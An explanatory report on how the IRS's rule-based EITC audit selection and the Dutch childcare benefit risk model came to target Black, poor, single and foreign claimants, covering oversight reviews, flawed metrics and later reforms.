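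The meeting was still taking place, with senior people attending and staff keeping detailed notes, when GAO returned to the subject for its 2024 report. GAO found from the notes that participants had reviewed some of the rules, but it found no evidence that anyone had systematically reviewed all the rules and filters. The division also had no guidance on how to check the DDB for bias against any group.

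The examiners who saw individual cases did not write the rules or plan the audits. Officials described this separation as one of the system's checks and balances, and it does make it hard for an employee to single someone out. It also means that an examiner who keeps seeing correct claims with outdated custody records can't fix the rule that flagged them. In 2015 the form for reporting problems with the filters had space to propose a change but not to describe a fault without a solution, and officials told GAO that nobody had used it to report a deficiency. When GAO followed up, it recorded that by 2018 the IRS had set up a system for examiners to send comments about selection to headquarters.

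### How unanswered letters lower the no-change rate

The division judged the DDB mainly by its no-change rate. A low rate is desirable because an audit that changes nothing burdens someone who filed correctly and uses an examiner's time. According to TIGTA, the rate for the division's EITC audits was 9.7% in fiscal 2017, 10.4% in 2018 and 13.3% in 2019. But the IRS counts default audits, which it closes because the taxpayer did not respond, as changes. These made up 25% to 36% of DDB audits between fiscal 2017 and 2022.

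Imagine 100 audits. Fifteen end with no change, 55 end with a change after the taxpayer replies, and 30 letters go unanswered. The IRS reports a no-change rate of 15%. Among the 70 people who replied, the rate is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. The share of all 100 who were entitled to what they claimed could be higher or lower than 21%, because it depends on the people who did not reply. If q is the share of those 30 whose claims were correct, then

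true no-change rate = 15% + 30% × q

| Share of the silent taxpayers with correct claims (q) | True no-change rate |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| One in ten | 18% |
| The same as among those who replied (21%) | 21% |
| Half | 30% |

The reported 15% is accurate only if every taxpayer who didn't respond had made an incorrect claim. Excluding those audits gives an accurate rate only if taxpayers with correct claims were as likely to respond as those with incorrect ones.

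IRS officials believe that few of the people who don't respond would qualify for the EITC. They told GAO that past research, which only partly addressed the question, did not suggest that many of them were eligible. This is plausible, since people who know their claim is wrong have little reason to write back. If officials are right, the true rate in the example is probably closer to 18% than to 30%.

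The same officials accepted that some people who don't respond are probably eligible, and honest claimants can have ordinary reasons for not answering. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, has pointed out that low-income taxpayers move more often, so they may never get the letter. They are also more likely to have trouble reading it, and those without bank accounts find it harder to prove their income. The IRS can't tell from its closed files which of the people who didn't respond were eligible, because they sent nothing in.

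Some of the 55 changes may also be default audits. In fiscal 2023, the taxpayer never replied in only about 60% of default audits, and the rest had insufficient or unsigned replies. At that ratio, 30 unanswered letters would come with 20 other default audits, leaving 50 audits in which the taxpayer either proved the claim or agreed to a change. The 15 audits without a change would be 30% of those 50. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the rate all three ways, which in this example gives 15%, 21% and 30%.

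The measure can also make one group look like a better target than another. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to respond. Suppose the division audits 100 people in each of two groups, 25 in each have correct claims, and people with correct and incorrect claims are equally likely to reply. If 60% of the first group and 80% of the second reply, the division records no-change rates of 15% and 20%, although both groups misreport equally often. A planner who relies on past results will then favour the kinds of returns that the first group files. The SRA model may have come to favour them too, because it looked for patterns in past audits that predicted a change. If the data marked unanswered audits as changes, some of its 44 rules may have been predicting who would not reply.

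IRS researchers estimated that nonresponse makes misreporting look more common than it is, but to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. If so, nonresponse affects the racial gap less than in the example. GAO reported this estimate without the underlying figures. IRS officials said they planned to study the issue further by building models with and without the unanswered audits.

A second measure might not have helped much. In its reply to GAO, the IRS said the yearly meeting already considered the revenue protected by each rule as well as its no-change rate. But money the IRS keeps because nobody answered its letter presumably counts as protected revenue. If it does, unanswered audits make a rule look better on both measures.

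### Scores from 2001 and rules nobody reviewed in full

Some of the DDB's risk scores differ for men and women, and the IRS had not updated them since the system began in 2001. GAO did not publish the scores or say which sex they treat as riskier. The difference may once have been justified. Children of separated parents more often live with their mothers, so men may wrongly claim a child more often. But custody patterns change, and the old scores don't reflect those changes. Reviewers could look for a difference between men and women more easily than one between races, because they could find it by reading the scores.

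Officials said that most of the rules check relationship, residence and duplicate claims, and that these had not changed since 2001. The documents the IRS gave GAO to support the rules' validity also dated from 2001. They contained an assessment of the rules and their no-change rates, but no explanation of why the IRS had written the rules.

Staff did adjust other criteria over the years. For fiscal 2015, according to GAO, the division asked for changes to the criteria on qualifying children to lower the no-change rate. Officials also said they had regularly evaluated the 2001 rules' performance. But if they judged a rule by its no-change rate, a rule that flagged many people who never reply would pass easily. A rule could also pass while flagging one group far more often than another, because the rate combines everyone the rule flags. Reviewers did not compare the data going into the DDB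 across groups, which they would have had to do to find such a problem.

### Missing and outdated records

The outside databases needed this kind of review most. The custody registry may have data on a child if a court has issued a divorce decree or if the child receives public assistance, so it covers some families much better than others. Its entries can also be out of date. The IRS does not check entries with the state child-support agencies that supply them, and it sends taxpayers who report an error to the state agency to have it corrected.

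The IRS had known about the registry's weaknesses since at least 2011, when it assessed whether the data were good enough for "math error authority", a power to correct a return without first sending a formal notice that the taxpayer can challenge in the Tax Court. It concluded that they were not, and also found geographic inconsistencies in the data the registry received. The IRS kept using the registry to select EITC claims for audit. Officials told GAO that the data are a strong indicator of risk, even if too weak to justify denying a claim outright.

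This distinction makes sense when the taxpayer replies, because an examiner can then weigh the documents against the registry. It means much less when the taxpayer doesn't reply, because the IRS then withholds the credit. If the father in the example doesn't reply, he loses his credit because of a custody record that the IRS considers too unreliable to justify denying it directly.

Kidlink generally covers only children born after 1998, which could have affected the quality of audit selection before 2015. It also records only parents, so it can't directly confirm a grandmother's claim for a grandson she is raising.

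Many parents' Social Security numbers are missing, and this gap in the data matters most for the racial gap in audits. Elzayn and colleagues measured how much more often the father's number was missing on Black claimants' returns. Hertz and his IRS colleagues came to a similar view of the cause. They identified two likely sources of bias in the selection process, outdated models and limited data on where children live and how they are related to the claimant. The DDB has to infer those facts from incomplete records, and they found that the resulting errors appear to raise the audit risk of Black EITC claimants relative to others.

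The numbers are missing especially often for Black and Hispanic fathers and Hispanic mothers, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS told the inspector general that these differences had probably raised the audit rate of Black taxpayers relative to others. It worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in the gaps, which helped considerably, especially for mothers. Fathers' numbers are still often missing, and among EITC claimants with dependants, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers.

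Reviewers would have needed an estimate of race to see the whole problem, but they could have seen part of it without one. A simple count would have shown that fathers' numbers were missing far more often than mothers'. A natural next step would have been to ask why, and which fathers were affected.

### A definition of fairness without groups

The people at the yearly meeting had no instruction to compare groups. In 2015 the division had no written definition of fairness in audit selection. A senior official told GAO informally that fairness meant a low no-change rate and criteria that included the law's eligibility requirements. Other officials said selection was fair because the DDB scored every return by the same criteria. The division had not decided what no-change rate would count as good or what rate would show that its selections were fair.

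Using the same criteria for everyone keeps employees from unfairly treating two identical returns differently. The IRS had reason to worry about that, because earlier in 2015 GAO had warned that weak controls in another IRS division could let staff select organisations for their religious or political views. But identical criteria don't protect people whose records are more often incomplete, because they treat a missing record the same way whatever the reason for it.

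The IRS had identified no risk of bias in its automated selection because the programs compared returns with third-party data, although its own study had found geographic inconsistencies in one of those sources four years earlier. When GAO asked it to define fairness, the IRS listed reasons why selection was already fair, including its reliance on rules and automation instead of human intervention. It was treating the absence of people as a safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with any assurance that people review the results.

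When the IRS judged staff on fairness, it looked at their behavior. The law requires the agency to rate employees each year on whether they treat taxpayers fairly and equitably. Employees could meet this standard by, for example, being professional and courteous with taxpayers and stating the facts accurately. Everyone in the division could pass while the DDB flagged Black claimants' returns too often.

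GAO made seven recommendations to the division in 2015, and the IRS generally agreed with them. In May 2018 the IRS issued an objective that the selection process for its audits by mail should be "impartial and fair and administered with the highest degree of integrity". It also introduced a certification form for managers to review. One item was whether someone had told the people setting the criteria, at each meeting, what the IRS expected of them. GAO accepted these steps and closed all seven recommendations as implemented. The form could confirm that staff had been told to be fair, but it gave managers no data on whether the selections were fair.

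The IRS had also written a fuller definition of fairness after GAO made a similar recommendation about the IRS's small-business division. It calls for pursuing people who don't comply, selecting returns by their likelihood of error across all areas of potential noncompliance, and respecting taxpayers' rights. GAO pointed out in 2024 that this definition does not explicitly consider race or any other demographic group. Reviewers could still have found a large part of the problem by applying the requirement to consider all areas of noncompliance. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a plan that gives three-quarters of a division's audits to one credit without comparing that credit with other sources of unpaid tax.

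The IRS says it does not and will not consider race when selecting returns. The policy still allows it to estimate race afterwards to check the results, which its research office began doing in 2023. Before then, the review left out race because the selection rules did.

### Regional warnings from 2019 to 2021

Complaints that the IRS audited the South too heavily are older than the DDB. In 1998 Bob Etheridge, a congressman from North Carolina, cited GAO figures showing that 11 Southern states had 47% of the IRS's random audits over three years but only 29% of the population. Those audits came from a different process, so they are not evidence about the DDB, but the disparity had already made regional differences a political issue.

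In April 2019 the news organisation ProPublica turned Bloomquist's estimates into a national map, which showed high audit rates in the Southeast, including areas with large Black and Hispanic populations. Senators raised the issue at a hearing that month. Division officials answered that they did not use geographic information to select returns. This was true, but it didn't address whether other data in the DDB, such as custody and birth records, varied by region and race.

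Representative Charlie Crist asked the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) to investigate. TIGTA compared the EITC claims the IRS received in 2019 with the audits the IRS did that fiscal year, by state. It also counted the claims the DDB had flagged. The last column below divides the number of audits by the number of flagged claims.

| State | Claims audited | Claims flagged by the DDB | Audits per 100 flagged claims |
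|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 2.50% | 3.87% | 64 |
| Alabama | 2.13% | 2.97% | 72 |
| Arkansas | 1.04% | 2.43% | 43 |
| Vermont | 0.31% | 0.64% | 48 |
| All 50 states | 0.95% | 1.89% | 50 |

The IRS audited claims at the highest rate in Mississippi, eight times the rate in Vermont, which had the lowest. TIGTA found that selection appeared disproportionate in certain Southern states, but attributed this to those states having more flagged returns, which it treated as signs of noncompliance.

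That explanation is circular, because the flags come from the system whose fairness was in question. If the DDB flags a correct claim because a father's number is missing, his state's apparent error rate rises. The comparison relied on flags instead of random audits, which could have shown how often people in each state actually made errors. TIGTA nonetheless wrote of the states' "disproportionate error rates".

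The flags don't fully explain the differences either. The DDB flagged claims in Alabama only slightly more often than in Arkansas, but the IRS audited claims in Alabama twice as often. Some audits came from other programs, so the last column is only a rough guide. But IRS officials later confirmed to GAO that audit rates vary by region even among the EITC returns that the agency's filters rate as riskiest. GAO could not establish why, but suggested that differences in the final risk score might be responsible.

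Only one of TIGTA's four recommendations concerned the regional pattern. TIGTA asked the IRS to tailor its EITC education to the states with the most flagged returns. Even this recommendation assumed that taxpayers were making the errors and that the filters were sound. The IRS rejected it, saying its outreach already covered all communities. TIGTA replied that the higher rate in the South indicated the outreach wasn't working there.

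The IRS accepted the other three. One was to consider how many credit claims it would audit if it audited them in proportion to their share of unpaid tax, which could have led to fewer EITC audits. The other two were meant to catch more high-risk EITC claims, such as those on 21,589 returns in fiscal 2019 that both the DDB and the refund-fraud filters flagged but the IRS did not select for audit before paying the refund.

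Managers told TIGTA that they had done limited research into the differences between states and could do a more thorough review. TIGTA's staff had made the table from the IRS's own databases and counts of flagged returns, without estimating anyone's race. The IRS began its research into racial disparities in January 2023, the month that Elzayn and colleagues released their working paper.

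## What the IRS changed after 2023, and how it checks the result

The IRS accepted the main finding within months. In May 2023, Commissioner Daniel Werfel acknowledged that the agency's methods for selecting EITC claims produced racial disparities. That September, he wrote to members of Congress that the disparities were unintended. In the letter, he promised to study the causes, change how the IRS selected claims, and conduct fewer mail audits of the EITC and some other refundable credits. He said early tests suggested that a new selection process could narrow the disparity while raising more money for each dollar spent on audits.

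TIGTA reviewed the results in its May 2025 report. By then the IRS had a new scoring model, two pilots and a much smaller program of EITC audits, but it had not decided how to judge whether any of these changes had worked.

### A new scoring model and two pilots

In 2024 the IRS largely replaced the old scoring model, which averaged the confidence values of its rules. The new model still works inside the DDB and ranks only the returns that the rules have flagged. It can move a wrongly flagged father down the list, but it can't select a return that the rules didn't flag. If the rules flag too many Black claimants, better ranking fixes only part of the problem.

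According to GAO, IRS officials judged this model during its pilot by the revenue its audits gained. Unlike the no-change rate, revenue reflects the size of errors as well as their number, but it doesn't measure fairness. In simulations by Elzayn and colleagues, predicting the size of credit overclaims instead of their likelihood widened the racial gap, so an agency that picks its model on revenue alone could choose the one with the wider gap.

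The two pilots would change more. One uses a machine-learning model to predict whether someone is eligible for refundable credits. The model is a possible replacement for the DDB's rules, its filters and its checks on where a child lives and how the child is related to the claimant. The IRS planned to start this pilot in fiscal 2025 and expected results about a year later. The other pilot, which began in August 2024, uses machine learning to find doubtful business expenses that sole proprietors report on Schedule C, in returns that claim the EITC or another refundable credit. The IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025.

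The eligibility pilot has the same aim as the DDB, which limits how much it can reduce the racial gap in audits. Judging by the simulations, even a perfect eligibility model would remove less than half of that gap among claimants. Unless its designers guard against it, a real model may also treat a missing father's number as a sign that a child is ineligible, as the DDB's rules did.

The business-expense pilot changes the aim of the audits. The IRS set it up to explore the Stanford team's finding that audits of more complex returns would raise more money with less disparity. Officials told TIGTA that giving priority to larger businesses may reduce the share of Black taxpayers among the people eligible for audit. But the pilot is much narrower than the rule in the simulation. The IRS conducts its audits by letter and checks only expenses, so they will seldom uncover unrecorded cash income.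 If the pilot raises little money, the IRS will learn something about auditing expenses by letter, but not much about whether looking for hidden income pays.

In both pilots, the IRS pays refunds before auditing people, whereas in most EITC audits it holds the money back. Someone who has already received a refund may have less reason to answer a letter than someone still waiting for one. The pilots could therefore have more default audits than the DDB for a reason unrelated to the models. For a fair comparison, the IRS would also need to pay the refunds on some returns chosen by the DDB before auditing them.

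### Fewer EITC audits, same selection

The largest change was a shift from EITC audits to other audits, which didn't require a new model. The division that handles refundable credits, now called Taxpayer Services, began 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal 2023 and 86,521 in fiscal 2024, a cut of 53%. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total fell by less than 1%. Planned staffing for EITC audits fell from the equivalent of 926 full-time employees in 2023 to 380 in 2024.

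A cut like this narrows the overall racial gap even if the IRS goes on selecting claimants exactly as before. A group's audit rate has two parts:

group's audit rate = (share who claim × claimants' audit rate) + (share who don't claim × other people's audit rate)

In the weighted count for 2014, 32.4% of Black taxpayers claimed the EITC and 3.00% of those claimants were audited, which accounts for 0.97 percentage points of Black taxpayers' 1.24% audit rate. Among everyone else, 17.3% claimed the credit and 1.04% of those claimants were audited, which accounts for 0.18 points of a 0.43% rate. Any cut in EITC audits therefore lowers the audit rate more for Black taxpayers. The table applies a cut of half to the 2014 figures. The last column shows the result if the IRS also spreads the saved audits evenly over people who don't claim the credit.

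| | 2014 | Half the EITC audits | Half the EITC audits, the rest moved to non-claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rate, Black claimants | 3.00% | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Audit rate, other claimants | 1.04% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| Ratio among claimants | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Audit rate, all Black taxpayers | 1.24% | 0.75% | 0.87% |
| Audit rate, all other taxpayers | 0.43% | 0.34% | 0.48% |
| Overall gap, in percentage points | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
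| Overall ratio | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The cut in EITC audits halves both the overall gap and a Black claimant's risk of an audit, but a Black claimant is still 2.9 times as likely as a non-Black claimant to get an audit letter. The improvement lasts only as long as the number of EITC audits stays low.

The ratio among claimants probably didn't stay exactly the same. The DDB works down from the highest score, so a smaller workload raises the cut-off and drops the claimants just above the old one. The ratio rises or falls depending on whether Black claimants are more or less common among the very highest scores than further down. The effect on the overall gap also depends on who received the extra 95,581 audits of other returns, which the IRS did not spread evenly.

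Those audits may be difficult to trace through the records. TIGTA found that the division's monitoring report and the agency-wide audit plan gave different numbers for several types of audit, although both totaled about 251,000. The IRS kept revising the plan and never issued a final version. It agreed to keep a log of changes.

In August 2022 the Treasury secretary told the IRS not to use new funding from the Inflation Reduction Act to raise audit rates for households earning less than $400,000. TIGTA did not assess whether the IRS had complied, but reasoned that cutting EITC audits made compliance more likely. The division's figures give that reasoning little support, because nearly all of its planned audits were of people with incomes below $400,000 and its total hardly fell. It mostly replaced audits of some people below that threshold with audits of others below it.

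### A check without a target

To check its results by race, the IRS research office uses BIFSG, the method the Stanford team used to estimate race from names and addresses. It gives each taxpayer a probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic categories. By early 2025 the office had done a preliminary analysis of the audits that the new scoring model selected. Officials said it would be premature to report findings until most of those audits had closed. They would then estimate the racial makeup of the people audited, along with the dollars assessed, the revenue protected and the no-change rate.

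The delay is reasonable for measuring how much money audits bring in, which the IRS knows only when they end. It is harder to justify for measuring racial disparities, because the IRS can calculate audit rates by group as soon as it has chosen the returns. If it waits for the audits to close, the model may already have chosen the next year's returns.

TIGTA's main criticism was that the IRS had set no target for reducing the gap and had not decided how it would use the results. Managers said they would compare future results with the disparities in the Stanford study and their own research. That gives them a starting point, but the study reported several disparities. The cut in EITC audits alone will look like success if the IRS compares the overall audit rates of Black and other taxpayers, but it may make no difference if the IRS uses the ratio of those rates among EITC claimants.

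IRS officials also told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk, whatever group they belong to. This is the hardest of the fairness standards to check. TIGTA said it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race among EITC claimants. The closed audits that officials planned to study can't provide that measurement, but the IRS's random audits can.

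Even with good data, the IRS would have to decide what it is looking for before it could set a target. The simulated audit rates for Black and other claimants imply very different shares for an IRS that makes no mistakes:

| Basis for the target | Black claimants' share of EITC audits |
|---|---|
| Same audit rate for everyone | 21% |
| Largest credit overclaims, with perfect knowledge | 33% |
| Largest total underreporting, with perfect knowledge | 11% |
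| Actual share in 2014 | 43% |

The actual share is well above all three, so the IRS could have aimed for a lower one without deciding which of the three is fair. But if a future check found, say, 30%, officials who care about credit overclaims could call that fair, while officials who count every unpaid dollar would conclude that Black claimants were receiving nearly three times their share of audits. Managers said their goal was to select taxpayers solely on their risk of noncompliance, but that goal doesn't specify which kind of noncompliance.

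TIGTA recommended that the IRS define its measures and monitor them. The IRS agreed to adopt a yearly process, "consistent with law and regulation", for monitoring "the demographics of audit selection".

### GAO's six recommendations

GAO had made six recommendations a year earlier, and the IRS agreed to all of them. GAO's page for the report lists all six as open, and its latest status notes are from January 2025.

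| GAO's recommendation | What the IRS said in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Calculate the no-change rate with and without default audits | It would present three versions of the rate at the yearly DDB review in June 2025 |
| Write guidance on using research about fairness when planning audits | It would include this in the fiscal 2026 plan, due in January 2026 |
| Review all the data, assumptions and other parts of the selection models systematically | It had a process, begun in January 2023, that could take three to four years to put fully into practice |
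| Write guidance on checking the DDB for bias between groups | It was drafting the guidance and would analyze selected cases by September 2025 |
| Judge the DDB by more than the no-change rate | Its yearly review already covered revenue protected |
| Test the reliability of the birth and custody databases | It would finish by July 2025 |

GAO asks for documents before it closes a recommendation, so the IRS may have acted on one that is still open. For two of the six, GAO was waiting for documents to show whether the steps the IRS described were enough.

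The database test may matter most for the racial gap, because a father's missing number or an outdated custody record affects a return before any model scores it. The three no-change rates would be easiest to produce, because the IRS already records which audits ended by default.

GAO has not since ranked the issue among its top priorities for the IRS. In June 2026 GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the Treasury secretary, counted 238 open recommendations to the IRS and asked for urgent attention to three areas: managing the agency's reorganization, collecting unpaid tax and improving service to taxpayers. The part about unpaid tax asks the IRS to evaluate the models that select high-income returns but doesn't mention the DDB or racial disparities.

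### Withdrawn equity orders and lost staff

The IRS's work on race began under federal policies that President Trump later withdrew. On January 20, 2025, he revoked Biden's first-day order on racial equity and, in a separate order, told agencies to end their equity plans and programs. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. Under that doctrine, a rule that treats everyone alike on paper can be unlawful if it falls much more heavily on one group without sufficient justification. The DDB closely fits that description.

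The April order concerns legal liability, not the measurement of audit rates by race. The January order on equity programs is probably the greater threat to the monitoring, because a yearly comparison of audit rates by race could easily count as an equity program. TIGTA was still doing its review in February 2025, so the IRS agreed to TIGTA's recommendation after the January orders and apparently did not read them as a ban on every demographic check. But the IRS's promise doesn't mention race, and its reference to "law and regulation" leaves room for the agency to compare ages, sexes or regions instead.

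The Treasury's directive on households under $400,000 lasted longer, and IRS officials told TIGTA that it was still in force. But the agency's stated priorities have changed. In January 2026, the chief executive's message in the IRS's *Agency Financial Report 2025* listed them as data-driven enforcement, digital service and taxpayer privacy. Under enforcement, it says the IRS uses artificial intelligence to find high-risk areas of noncompliance more accurately. The message does not discuss differences between groups.

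The agency also lost many of the people who could do the checking, including some in the research office, which estimates race for the IRS. Between January and May 2025, that office lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of them had designed, developed or overseen AI projects. The small team that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors. The IRS later rehired some of the people it had dismissed but moved many of them to other work, and a hiring freeze kept it from replacing the rest.

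These staff losses affect model review much more than case review. GAO reports that most of the AI systems the IRS uses to find fraud and noncompliance produce a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. The IRS can fairly easily replace that official with another trained employee. But comparing a model's selections across groups takes someone who understands both the model and the estimates of race, and in 2025 the IRS was losing such people just as its pilots were due to produce results.

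Staff cuts add to the problem. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its audit and collection staff in a year. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits, the agency may not have enough data to train new models or update old ones when tax laws change. One official said the IRS may not deploy a model for ranking returns because nobody may be available to do the audits.

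*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 TIGTA found no documents showing how staff had tested four of the five "high-impact" uses of AI it examined. The strictest federal rules apply to this category. Managers said that they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to write the checks down. That may be true, but without records a later reviewer can't tell whether anyone compared the results for different groups. Bracken doesn't name the five systems, so they may not include the EITC models. The IRS said it had adopted TIGTA's recommendation to standardize and document the checks, and that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use.

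### Whom the IRS audits now

The staff cuts have reduced in-person audits more than audits by letter. The division that audits small businesses and self-employed people started no new audits from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended in September, according to The Fiscal Times. The extra tax that examiners proposed after in-person audits fell from $24.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, according to the tax blog Taxgirl (2026), while the amount from audits by letter rose in 2025. In the 2014 data, nearly all of the racial gap came from audits by letter, so a shift toward them would tend to widen the gap again, unless the letters now go to different people.

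The IRS still audits the very rich far more often than anyone else. For tax year 2021, the latest with complete figures, it audited 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those between $5 million and $10 million and 0.9% of those between $1 million and $5 million, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. The rate for most types of return was between 0.1% and 0.4%, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?*. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that people with middle incomes are the least likely to be audited, and that the poorest still receive a large share of audits.

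The figures for 2021 are too early to show what the changes achieved, since the IRS received those returns two years before it revised the scoring model. If the IRS keeps to its present schedule, it will publish complete audit rates for tax year 2023, the first year scored by the new model, in the Data Book for fiscal 2027. The Data Book gives rates by income and type of return but has no figures by race.

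## The Dutch childcare benefit model and the people who reviewed its selections

At the IRS, almost nobody looked at a return before the audit letter went out. The Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, then a division of the tax office, used a computer model to pick out applications for childcare benefit. An employee then decided each one by hand, so the model never refused a parent money on its own. Even so, for years the staff reviewed poor, single and foreign parents far more often than others. The office did not look closely at whom the model was picking until late 2019, around the time it stopped using the model.

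### A benefit that the office pays in advance

Childcare benefit helps parents who work or study pay for a registered nursery or childminder. About 583,000 households receive it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefit covers up to 96% of costs for the poorest households and 33.3% for the richest, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The office pays monthly advances based on the income parents expect to earn and the care they expect to use, then works out the final amount after the year ends. Parents whose advances were too high have to pay back the difference.

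The office therefore had a good reason to check early. Its director told the data protection authority that the risk classification model was meant to catch mistakes while the office was still paying advances, which would spare parents a large bill later. The office also wanted to catch fraud. A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the government presented the model to parliament as one of its measures against organised benefit fraud.

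According to Amnesty, the tax office also had a financial motive to reclaim as much money as it could, whether or not a parent had done anything wrong. It had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough to cover their own cost.

### How the model scored an application

Each month, the benefits system prepared a draft decision for every payment. From April 2013 to November 2019, before the money went out, staff ran the drafts for childcare benefit and rent benefit through the model, which gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2, according to a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister responsible for benefits, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021). Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

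An employee told the data protection authority that reviewers received the top 100 each month, but that can't have been the usual number for childcare benefit. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which the ministry sent to parliament in April 2022, reports about 26,000 childcare reviews from 2014 to 2019, or more than 350 a month.

Employees trained the model on thousands of past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, using dozens of indicators, such as income, debts to the office, the number of children and the distance between home and nursery. For each indicator, the model looked for the value at which incorrect applications became more common. If errors were more frequent among parents who lived over 10 kilometres from the nursery, for instance, 10 kilometres became the threshold. The more sharply an indicator separated correct from incorrect applications,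 the more weight it received.

The model also weighed indicators together. For example, it combined the number of residents at an address with the number of children, because two registered people could be a single parent and a child or two adults with no child there. An indicator only had to correlate with errors. Nobody checked beforehand whether it had anything to do with their cause, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) acknowledged in a second letter two weeks later.

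One indicator was the share of the childcare bill that parents paid themselves. Staff had found more errors among parents who paid a small share, so a small share raised the score considerably. But that share depends mainly on income, so the indicator was largely a proxy for low income, and the model already used income directly.

The first training examples came mostly from earlier manual reviews, plus some cases from a forerunner of the tax office's fraud blacklist. Later examples included applications the model had selected, so it could reinforce its own bias. The office also added some randomly chosen applications over the years. It could have used these to compare how often each group made errors, but no such comparison appears in its accounts of its evaluations.

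### Which nationality data the office used

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the childcare benefit model did not use second nationalities. Its indicator recorded only whether the applicant was Dutch, so someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch. Staff did use second nationalities elsewhere. The affair is commonly described differently. For example, Bouwmeester (2023) writes in *System failure in the digital welfare state* that the algorithm disproportionately targeted minorities with a second nationality.

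| Where the office used nationality | Which data | Period |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for childcare benefit | Dutch or not Dutch | From 2013 by the office's account, and from at least March 2016 by its documents, until October 2018 |
| The model, for rent benefit | Dutch or not Dutch | Until April 2019 |
| The benefits system's records | Second nationalities of Dutch citizens | Collected until January 2014, and still partly there in February 2020 |
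| Investigations of suspected organised fraud | Every nationality on record for the people involved | 2013 to June 2019 |

According to the state secretary's first letter, staff put the indicator in the model because of the Bulgarian case and because, in their experience, applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes struggled with the forms and made more mistakes. Under the law, nationality matters only for establishing whether an applicant lives in the country lawfully, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. A French nurse who was registered in Utrecht and entitled to the benefit would have scored as riskier than a Dutch colleague in identical circumstances. The data protection authority concluded that the office could have used less intrusive data and that the indicator was unlawful and discriminatory.

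The office's analysts dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, not because anyone had judged it unfair. Its weight had shrunk as the model received more examples of correct applications from people who weren't Dutch.

### Who had the highest scores

In November 2019, an advisory committee on benefits asked the office about the model, and staff examined the 1,000 highest childcare scores from a random month that year. Their review provides the clearest evidence of who received high risk scores.

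| | 1,000 highest scores | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Household income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Three or more children in care | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| More than 10 km from the nursery | 3.8% | 0.9% |

By these figures, a household with an income under €20,000 was more than 50 times as likely as a better-off one to be among the top 1,000. The figures date from after the office had removed the nationality indicator, yet people without Dutch nationality were still nearly five times as common in the top 1,000 as elsewhere. Income and family situation presumably account for part of that difference. Another indicator, which measured how long ago the applicant's citizen service number had become active, may also account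 for part of it. According to the office's privacy assessment, this indicator was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Half of the parents whom staff reviewed had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. The benefits office has since accepted that the indicator had a discriminatory effect.

Staff did not review every application with a top score. They skipped those in which nothing had changed, those they had checked recently and those already under objection. But the people they reviewed from 2015 to 2019 were much like the top scorers as a whole. The reviewed group's average income was €14,948, compared with €38,485 for all recipients, and 23% had a partner, compared with 86%. People without Dutch nationality made up 21% of that group and 4% of recipients, so they were roughly six times as likely as Dutch parents to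 be reviewed.

Some of the indicators did concern the right to the benefit. Parents qualify for care while they work, and the hours of care that the reviewed parents requested implied that the partner who worked less worked 147 hours a month, compared with 57 for recipients in general. In 9% of the reviewed cases, the child was registered at a different address from the applicant, compared with 1% overall, according to *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an annex to the ministry's analysis. A reviewer would have had good reason to ask about either.

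The ministry also offers the demographic explanation that poor households receive the largest benefits and so run the greatest risk of a large repayment. This explanation fits the model's stated purpose better than it fits how the office built the model. The examples were marked correct or incorrect, and the office described the score as the chance of an error, not the sum at stake. The state secretary conceded that the office could not rule out bias.

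Reviewers cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the applications the model selected for both benefits. How impressive that rate is depends heavily on what staff counted as an error, as with the IRS's no-change rate.

### What staff knew when they reviewed an application

Amnesty International found that reviewers got no information about why an application had a high score. The office also told the data protection authority in writing that reviewers did not know why the system had selected a case. The state secretary added that they didn't know the score either. They were supposed to compare the application with the legal requirements and reach their own conclusion.

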